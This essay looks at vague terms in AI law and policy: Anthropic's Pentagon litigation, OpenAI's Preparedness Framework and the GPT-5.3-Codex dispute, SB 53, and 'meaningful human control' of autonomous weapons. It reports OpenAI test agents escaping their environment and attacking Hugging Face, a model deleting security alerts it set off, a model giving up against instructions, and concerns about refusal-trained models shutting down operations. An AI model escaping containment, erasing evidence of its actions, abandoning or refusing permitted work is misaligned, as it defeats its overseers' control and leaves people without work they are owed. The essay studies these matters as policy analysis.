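Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it a risk under two laws. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused one of the laws, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She also noted that the department was free to choose another vendor.

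A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in mid-November.

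Neither case was a claim for breach of contract, so the judges did not have to rule on whether any use of Claude counted as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, or whether those terms were too vague to enforce. The majority's worry about shutdowns concerns how a model behaves, not what a contract forbids. A model trained to refuse certain requests can refuse a borderline one before any person has considered it. Something like this happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A contract term that a court interprets afterwards cannot interrupt an operation in this way.

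### What other companies agreed to

By late February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all accepted "any lawful purpose", as defined by the department, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. Earlier that month, Axios had reported only an official's claim that one of the three had agreed and the others were flexible.

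For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. In July 2025 Anthropic and its three rivals each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That purpose is at least as vague as either of Anthropic's exclusions. The Pentagon was apparently willing to pay for work described in such terms, so it can't have found vague wording alone unacceptable.

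OpenAI's later agreement for classified work, which it published in part, combines both approaches. The agreement allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI's system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced an added term against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

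The weapons clause relies on other rules to define its limit. This makes it easier to apply than a bare reference to autonomy, because a lawyer can look up what department policy requires. But the department writes that policy. Where the limit depends on policy rather than law, the department can loosen its promise without breaking it by changing the policy, unless the contract ties the clause to the policy in force when the parties signed.

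## Autonomy as a term in laws and safety frameworks

A lawyer can look up the department's policy to learn what OpenAI's weapons clause forbids, but most laws and safety frameworks that mention autonomy offer no such policy. How much this matters depends on which sense of the word the drafters meant and on the consequences for someone whose system is a borderline case.

### Three senses of one word

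In ancient Greece, a city was autonomous if it lived under its own laws. Philosophers later applied the word to people who govern themselves, deciding what matters to them and acting on it. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without a person operating it, so even a thermostat has a little autonomy. AI developers also use the word for a model's ability to keep making progress on a long task, such as a programming project that would take a person all day.

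A system can have autonomy in one sense and lack it in another. A thermostat runs for years without anyone touching it but can't carry out a project. A coding model might be capable of a week's work but still need permission for every command because its user chose that setting.

The word "autonomy" is ambiguous, but context usually makes its meaning clear. The EU's AI Act uses it in the definition of an AI system to mean that a machine can act without human involvement. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes before the articles) warns that manipulative AI can impair people's autonomy. Few readers will confuse the two senses.

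People sometimes talk past each other about autonomy, though. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Common Dreams quoted a critic who disliked the word "rogue" and thought people were confusing autonomy with a badly designed reward, since OpenAI had given the models their task. The critic seems to have used "autonomy" to mean self-government. The critic could be right, and so could someone who calls the attack autonomous because it went on for days without human direction.

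Choosing one sense of "autonomy" removes the ambiguity but leaves the vagueness. Two people who agree that the word refers to carrying out long tasks can still be unsure whether a four-hour task is long enough.

### Four ways to vary

Even in the engineering sense, autonomy varies in at least four ways: how long a system runs unattended, what it can do, which actions need approval, and how well it handles unexpected situations. Three hypothetical systems illustrate the difficulty.

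| System | Runs unattended for | Can do | Needs approval for | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding robot | three weeks | one weld | nothing | stops |
| Purchasing agent | one night | order from listed suppliers | orders over £500 | tries the next supplier on the list |
| Coding agent | 40 minutes | anything on one computer | nothing | makes a new plan |

The robot ranks first on duration, and the coding agent ranks first on range of action and ability to adapt. There may be no answer to which ranks first overall, as with the two jobs that differed in pay and hours.

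A system can also be a borderline case on a single dimension. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a manager to approve an £800 order, and the order goes through if she doesn't reply within ten minutes. If she is asleep, the order passes the company's approval procedure even though nobody approved it. Or suppose the agent stops every hour to ask a question, and another AI model answers it. It is unclear whether the agent needs outside help, since no human gives any.

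Duration, which looks like the easiest dimension to measure, can mean either how long an agent works or how long a person would need for the same task. An agent may take ten minutes to finish a job that takes a skilled programmer six hours. The research group METR rates models by how long their tasks take people, and by that measure this agent handles long tasks. A security guard worried about what happens while nobody is watching would care more about the ten minutes.

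Which dimension matters therefore depends on why someone is asking, as it did for the chicken coop. A drafter who writes "autonomy" without stating a purpose leaves the reader to guess which dimension is meant.

### "Varying levels of autonomy"

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to a recital, autonomy here means some degree of independence from human involvement.

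The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the AI Act's autonomy requirement so broadly that it excludes only systems that work solely through full manual human involvement. A system is independent enough if a person types in some figures and it produces an output that nobody specified exactly, which even a pocket calculator would seem to do.

The word "infers" mostly determines which systems count as AI systems. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a spreadsheet, using weights for income and debt that its staff chose. The spreadsheet produces scores without human help, so it has as much autonomy as a machine-learning model doing the same job. But it is not an AI system, because the recital excludes systems that only follow rules people wrote. If the lender instead trains a model on past loans to find the weights, that model probably is an AI system.

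The difference could be expensive, because the Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and imposes duties on data, documentation and human oversight. Borderline cases of inference could easily end up in court, where the Commission's guidelines do not bind the judges, but borderline cases of autonomy hardly ever will. So although "varying levels of autonomy" is vague, less depends on it than on any other part of the definition.

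Autonomy matters more in the Act's article on human oversight, which requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of a high-risk system. Because the duty rises with the degree of autonomy, nobody has to find the point where autonomy begins, and a tiny difference between two systems doesn't determine whether there is any duty at all. A lender and a regulator may still disagree about what is commensurate.

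### When a car drives itself

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if equipment in the vehicle controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". The definition does not depend on how long the trip lasts or how well the car handles roadworks.

The government can authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Once it is authorized, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the system is on, and a company is responsible for its behaviour.

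The definition still has borderline cases. Suppose a technician in an office watches camera feeds and can order cars to stop. She is clearly monitoring with a view to immediate intervention if she watches one car with her finger on the button, and clearly not if she is responsible for 500 cars and only reads fault reports. At around ten or twenty cars, it is hard to say whether she meets the definition.

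This matters to the manufacturer and to the official who decides whether to authorize the cars, but they can argue about it before anybody drives one. It matters much less on the road, because after a crash the immunity depends on whether the car was authorized and its authorized feature was engaged, which the car's records can usually show. The Act thus limits the vague question to the authorization decision and gives motorists a test they can apply from the driving seat.

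"Safely" is the vaguer word, since the Act explains it as an "acceptably safe standard". Ministers must publish principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A motorist doesn't have to apply that standard either.

### A company's own words, made binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, lets AI companies choose their own terms and makes those terms binding. According to Fortune (2026), it applies to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

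The law also requires companies to follow their frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they have, except statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any important change and give its reasons.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says of AI developers that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). As with a contract, a developer that chose its own rules can't easily complain of unfair surprise, and it can amend the wording before its next release.

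OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds called High and Critical for several dangerous abilities. The company promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized", and an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends how to meet that standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets".

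Under the framework, a High cybersecurity rating triggers tighter security and safeguards against misuse by customers. The dispute concerned additional safeguards against misalignment, which protect against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research while they use it on a large scale inside the company.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis written before the dispute, concluded that a High rating "probably" triggered those safeguards automatically. The word "probably" is modest evidence that the framework's text left a careful reader in some doubt even before the dispute gave anyone a reason to read it as ambiguous.

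### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The safety report for the release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes how the company monitored its own staff's use of the model. The monitoring happened after the fact, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

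In a note in the same section, OpenAI explained why it thought it had not broken its framework. The company had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that a High rating in cybersecurity alone required the safeguards. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this explicit in later versions.

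The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and so violating SB 53. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" and reports the spokesperson's claim that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher), which gives the Midas Project's side, reports that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with him.

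OpenAI was right to call the framework's requirement "ambiguous", because it can be read as setting either one condition or two, with no range of readings in between. On the critics' reading, the safeguards were required because the model was High in cybersecurity, whether or not it was autonomous, and OpenAI had more or less admitted that its monitoring fell short. Whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy matters only on OpenAI's reading.

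### What the tests showed

Nolan described long-range autonomy as the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy", meaning a good test and a pass mark. It said it had relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

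Some of the published evidence supports OpenAI. Irregular, a security firm, tested the model on realistic attacks that required planning over several stages and recovering from mistakes, and the model solved none. It did about as well as earlier models on coding tasks from OpenAI's projects, and slightly worse than them at diagnosing faults that had delayed OpenAI's researchers for a day or more.

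Other results in the same report suggest the opposite. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and its predecessor at eight, though one success in 16 attempts at an attack was enough to count. In one attack, it found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts it had set off. OpenAI thought these results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre reported that the model was still finding new results on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But the centre's experts worked with the model, and it is unclear from the report how much they steered it.

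The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This shows that OpenAI's models were ahead of others, but not that any of them was autonomous enough for the framework.

Irregular's tests include a borderline case. When the model stopped before solving a challenge, often because it had asked for a hint or given up against its instructions, the testers used a command that made it continue. It seems unclear, even when all the facts are known, whether a model that works for hours with such prompting is operating independently. No human gave it ideas, but it would have stopped without the command. A developer could automate the command with a few lines of code, so for safety purposes it would probably be wiser to count those hours as independent work.

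OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but rated it High because it could not rule that out. On long-range autonomy, it admitted that its tests were weak, yet treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been equally cautious there, it would have had to rule out long-range autonomy before withholding the safeguards, and it said it had no robust way to do that. The word "autonomy" doesn't explain this difference, though the framework may allow it.

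### Days without a human

The agents in the Hugging Face attack used the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. Johnston said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), "In February, we warned that OpenAI may have skipped on its required safeguards." He argued that the models behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now.

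The attack removes OpenAI's earlier defence for the newer models. The company had rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, so if the model also had long-range autonomy, both readings of the framework required the safeguards. The attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

The attack clearly falls within the purpose of the safeguards, even if the phrase "long-range" leaves some room for argument. It lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and perhaps no single agent worked for very long, so someone could dispute whose autonomy it was. But according to the system card, the safeguards were there because a capable model might copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research. Agents that pass work to one another are at least as worrying in that respect as one agent that never stops.

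Experts also asked whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading suggested that they had, but conceded that the language was open to dispute. The threshold refers to previously unknown exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones in the attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions on this and said it would publish a technical report. In September it rated its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity, so the company was able to apply the threshold despite its vagueness.

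### What the state did

In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating OpenAI. The July attack did not give the office an easy case under SB 53 either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. SB 53 defines the incidents that companies must report fairly precisely, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. In this case, the more precise definition excluded an alarming incident.

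In August, OpenAI asked for the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording describes what a model does to others, so applying it would not require deciding how autonomous the model was.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly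 disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful", unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the state also seeks court orders and any profits from the practices.

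These older laws are at least as vague as the Preparedness Framework. But in a case about whether OpenAI's safety promises misled people, the court will ask how the public was likely to understand them. OpenAI's private interpretation of its framework would then help the company much less than it did in February.

It is also uncertain whether the state could have used SB 53 to enforce the Preparedness Framework. Nolan described its commitments as legally binding in February but called the document voluntary in July. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy the new law. Anthropic had already done something similar. Gallagher argues that it kept its detailed safety policy outside the law's scope and submitted a thinner one for compliance. If a company can do this, it can choose which of its promises a court may interpret.

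### Who decided what the words meant

Vagueness probably contributed least to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project said OpenAI couldn't prove that. Neither side argued that the model was too close to the boundary for anyone to classify. More testing might have settled the matter, which would make the model at most a relative borderline case, like the documents that a judge can sort with more work.

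The dispute arose from ambiguous wording, if the wording was ambiguous at all. But OpenAI removed the ambiguity with one sentence in the system card on the day it released the model, when the clarification worked in its favour.

The lack of measurements was a more lasting problem. Even if everybody had accepted OpenAI's reading in February, nobody outside the company could have checked whether the model met the second condition. Defining long-range autonomy more sharply, for example as 24 hours of useful work without human input, would not have helped much, because somebody would still have had to run a good 24-hour test.

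Most of the trouble arose because OpenAI interpreted its own promise. It chose between the two readings, picked the proxy tests, and decided that doubts about autonomy should count against the safeguards. A court might have preferred the reading less favorable to OpenAI, since courts sometimes interpret contracts against the party that drafted them. Even with the same imperfect wording, an independent body could have asked for better tests before the release, but Gallagher points out that no such body exists.

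A later complaint suggests that clearer terms would not have been enough. In its May framework, OpenAI said it would assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and give it a risk tier from one to three in each. The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had released preview and full versions of GPT-5.6, and then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. Doubts about what belongs in tier two don't make it unclear whether a tier is missing. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. That framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, which the attorney general could check by asking for them.

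## Meaningful human control as a legal test

A law about autonomy has to classify machines. A law could instead test what people still control, which in debates about weapons is usually called "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from campaigners, and there is no case law on its use for weapons. However, courts have applied similar tests in cases about taxi drivers and loan applicants, with more definite results.

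Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, traces the phrase's influence to a briefing paper for a UN meeting of experts in May 2014. The briefing paper raised questions that are still open, such as when control stops being meaningful and whether programming a weapon can count as controlling it.

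The group had already used the phrase in a 2013 paper on British policy, and the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) points out that it was used there in two ways. The group wanted Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and also not to develop weapons that could attack without such control. The first commitment is a rule for commanders, which an officer might break by firing an ordinary missile carelessly. The second restricts design, so it applies to a weapon before anyone has used it. Some campaigners later defined an autonomous weapon as one that operates without meaningful human control, which makes the definition as vague as the phrase.

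### Four lists of criteria

Crootof quotes four organizations that have tried to say what "meaningful human control" requires. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, proposed three minimum conditions in 2014. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reviewed the literature and named three essential components. Article 36 and the Red Cross each published a list in 2016.

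| | ICRAC | CNAS | Article 36 | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the human knows | the full situation in the target area, including changes since planning | enough to ensure that the action is lawful | the aim, the technology and the context | not listed |
| What the human does | thinks actively about the attack, with time to deliberate | makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon | judges and acts in time | has scope to oversee the weapon |
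| Stopping it | rapid suspension or abortion of the attack | not listed | potential for timely intervention | deactivation if need be |
| The weapon | not listed | design, testing and training that ensure effective control | predictable, reliable and transparent | strict limits on task, targets, surroundings, area and time |
| Accountability | not listed | not listed | "to a certain standard" | not listed |

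The lists differ most over when a person must exercise control. ICRAC's list requires someone to be thinking about the target during the attack, whereas an operator could meet CNAS's conditions before launch and have no further involvement. The Red Cross's list is the easiest for an outsider to check, because it mostly concerns limits that can be written into an order.

Crootof thinks such lists advance the debate but are still imprecise. States that adopted the CNAS version would argue over the meaning of "sufficient information" and "proper training" instead of "meaningful". That is still progress, because an investigator can look up what training an operator had.

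The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general theory in 2018 with two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a captain wants to shoot down missiles but not airliners. A gun that would hold its fire if an airliner appeared tracks her reasons in that respect, but a gun that fires at anything fast does not, even if an officer watches every shot. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

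This explains why a person can be close to a weapon without controlling it, or have a good deal of control from far away. The test would be demanding to apply, though, because a tribunal would have to find out what the gun would have done in circumstances that never arose. Good records of how the gun was tested could supply part of the answer.

Tracing a result to a person doesn't make that person criminally liable. Crootof imagines an operator who makes an informed decision to deploy a well-tested weapon, which then does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it deliberately. We can identify who was in control, but international criminal law requires wilful conduct, and nobody acted wilfully. Crootof proposes filling this gap with a separate system of civil liability for states.

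### The red light and the ship's gun

Crootof thinks there is little doubt about the extreme cases. A well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves every action a weapon takes has meaningful control of it. Someone with poor training and no information who pushes a button whenever a red light comes on is only a rubber stamp, and will probably take the blame if something goes wrong.

Both of these people approve every action, so both would satisfy a rule that required only human approval. The difference between them must be in what they know and whether they could sensibly refuse.

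Crootof sees a wide grey area between them, and one of the hardest cases is a defensive weapon that works faster than people can. Suppose a missile approaches a warship at 700 metres a second, and the ship's gun can't hit it until it is 2.1 kilometres away, which leaves the crew three seconds. An hour earlier, a trained officer checked that no civilian aircraft were nearby and switched the gun to automatic, and it now fires before she knows there is a missile.

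The gun fails ICRAC's conditions because nobody deliberates about the target. It meets CNAS's conditions if an hour-old check counts as sufficient information. It probably meets the Red Cross's, since it has one task, one kind of target and an off switch. Article 36's list is harder to apply, because the officer could intervene in principle but would have only three seconds to do it.

Few people would want to take the gun away from the crew, and Crootof cites weapons like it as an objection to ICRAC's definition. A defender of the definition could answer that the crew does not meaningfully control the gun while it fires, but that this is acceptable because it shoots at missiles over open sea. That seems better than stretching the word "control" to cover every weapon we would like to keep. It is also close to the Red Cross's current position. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group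 of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers would be off limits, because it may be carrying civilians again a few hours later.

The gun becomes a borderline case in the strict sense only when we vary the timing of the officer's check. A check made two minutes before the missile arrives is recent enough, and one made two days before is useless near a busy air route. No particular minute separates the two, and the same is true of the 600 seconds of loan review.

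A single approval that covers many targets raises a different problem, because the person who gives it may not have chosen the individual targets. Suppose one officer watches live video of twelve tanks on a road and sends twelve drones to destroy them. A second officer sends twelve drones to search a hundred square kilometres for six hours and destroy any tank they recognize. Each officer gave one approval for up to twelve strikes, but the first chose the tanks to be destroyed, while the second specified only the type of target.

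Delegates in Geneva had to address this difference in September 2026, when deciding what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the group understood "specific group of targets" to mean targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system picks the objects within it, the system still counts as autonomous.

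This distinction is useful and deals with both officers, but it has its own borderline cases. For example, an officer might approve an order to destroy the vehicles in a certain valley, and three more might then drive in. The distinction also determines only whether the rules apply to a system, not how much control they require.

### Three states that agree on the words

Crootof describes three imaginary states that all support meaningful human control but interpret it differently. State X thinks it requires informed human approval of each action, with a person "in the loop". State Y thinks a person "on the loop", who watches the weapon and can veto its actions, is enough. State Z thinks the original programming can be enough control, so people may be "off the loop". Campaigners for a ban tend to agree with X. According to one observer, an American delegate at the 2014 meeting implied something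 like Z's view, that people would naturally control autonomous weapons because they program them.

The disagreement among X, Y and Z seems to go beyond where to draw a line on a single scale of control. People who disagree about a vague boundary usually agree on the clear cases and hesitate over those in between, but X, Y and Z don't hesitate. If a weapon hunts tanks for six hours while someone who can call it off watches, Y considers it a clear case of control and X a clear case of its absence. Learning more about the weapon would change neither state's mind, and only Y would care about setting a time limit within which the operator must be able to call it off.

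So the three states either mean different things by "control" or disagree about what people owe to those they may kill. Either way, borderline cases aren't the problem. A treaty could end the disagreement by specifying in one short sentence which state's version of control it requires, but it would lose the support of at least one state.

### Agreeing first and defining later

Crootof thinks the imprecision may be an advantage. International law depends on consent, and states find it easier to agree on a broad principle first and argue about its content later. For example, they could all declare that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A loose phrase can also cover weapons that nobody has built yet. She expects its meaning to become more concrete as states apply it in reviews of new weapons.

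Crootof argues that "meaningful human control" should not be read in a way that undermines attackers' existing duties under the law of war. They must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. She argues that ICRAC's definition would undermine these duties if it applied to every attack. A guided missile may give its user less control than a bomber's pilot has, but it may also kill fewer civilians. CNAS observed that a thrown rock could never be called back, and that people have attacked without a perfect view of the target since the catapult.

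Crootof would therefore reject any definition that put control ahead of the safety of soldiers or civilians. This seems right about civilians but too strong about soldiers. Most weapons bans, including the ban on poison gas, make some soldiers less safe, and they are still part of the law of war.

Others thought the phrase too loose to be law at all. The report of the UN's 2015 expert meeting recorded that several states found it "too vague, subjective and unclear", and it includes a warning that using the phrase as a legal criterion could undermine existing rules on targeting. Ten years later, the Lieber Institute article concluded that the phrase had still not produced a clear, enforceable standard. It argued that the idea works better as a framework for reviewing weapons before deployment than as a test on the battlefield. One of its examples is a system that does the planning now done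 by military staff. If the law requires only that somebody can switch such a system off, an army could comply even if no human had planned anything.

The complaint that "meaningful human control" is too vague is fair when the phrase stands alone, since parties could sign it without changing what they do. The complaint has less force when the phrase comes with a list of requirements, though these lists can be weak too. The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report gathered states' suggestions for what humans must retain. One item was the ability to exercise judgment to the extent that the law of war requires, which doesn't help a commander who doesn't know what the law requires.

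### "Unnecessary suffering"

The law of war has long relied on vague terms. Since 1868 states have agreed not to use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and they also may not use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Crootof compares "meaningful human control" to these two rules, which clearly forbid some weapons and clearly permit others, but leave room for honest disagreement about the rest.

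The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the old rules left some disputes about weapons unsettled. Campaigners against anti-personnel landmines argued that the mines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not indiscriminate. The existing rule could not settle the dispute, so the states that wanted a ban wrote one in 1997 that named anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the prohibition of unnecessary suffering a cardinal principle, but it could not say definitively whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its own survival was at stake.

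So a vague term can still be law, but nobody should expect it to stop powerful states from keeping a weapon they want. Precise terms have limits too. What the landmine treaty forbids has always been fairly clear, yet European states have recently been leaving it because of threats from Russia, as Al-Monitor (2026) noted in March.

### The American alternative

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control" since it appeared. It has argued that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real problems, and that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context because computers do some things better than people.

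The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, has explained that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. State Y could accept that, and Z probably could too.

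"Appropriate" is at least as vague as "meaningful", so the choice between them can't be about precision. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" because it is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on the context. That dependence on context may be why a government that wants to keep its options open would like "appropriate".

Unlike the phrase "meaningful human control", the directive sets out a procedure. The 2023 version required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces received them. It exempted several kinds of weapon from this review, including supervised systems, such as the ship's gun, that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

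The wording also matters for the weapons clause in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, because the clause depends partly on department policy. If that policy requires human judgment rather than human control, the part of the clause that relies on it may rule out very little.

### Geneva, 2026

States negotiate about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible instrument. The draft dated 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), doesn't contain the word "meaningful". It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and it lists ways to achieve this. States should, among other things:

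- put the weapons under a responsible chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself.

A military lawyer could check an operation against most of this list, but the duty itself had weakened. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate control and judgement. A year later, the wording was that states "should ensure" such control.

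Specific requirements also changed during the negotiations. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the drafters had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users. A version of that requirement had returned by the summer, when the Red Cross urged states to keep it. Citing anonymous sources, Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) reported that American and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable and reliable" in the last 15 hours of the September session. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) added that human review of targets selected by AI had also been removed.

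Some of the argument in September was about vague words, and it did not always lead to more precise ones. In den Bosch told delegates that he had replaced "substantially" with "material" because "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He also cut a whole paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" for sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

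The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* suggests that delegates who discussed the report a week later did not all understand it the same way. The United States called the paragraphs on control and human judgment a critical advance. Italy said that people could exercise these "directly or indirectly". Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. On the last day of the group's session, Türkiye had stated that the references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

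EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the group's definition of these weapons was "Consensus Without Agreement." One could ask the same about control. The first stage of Crootof's strategy had worked, since states with very different views had accepted a common text. But twelve years after the briefing paper, several of them still declined to say what the text required.

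At the Review Conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. When the conference ended on 21 November, states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had not committed to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, attributed the weak outcome to Russia's opposition.

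The fullest account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who campaigns for binding rules. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone, leaving an "instrument" whose legal status nobody had settled.

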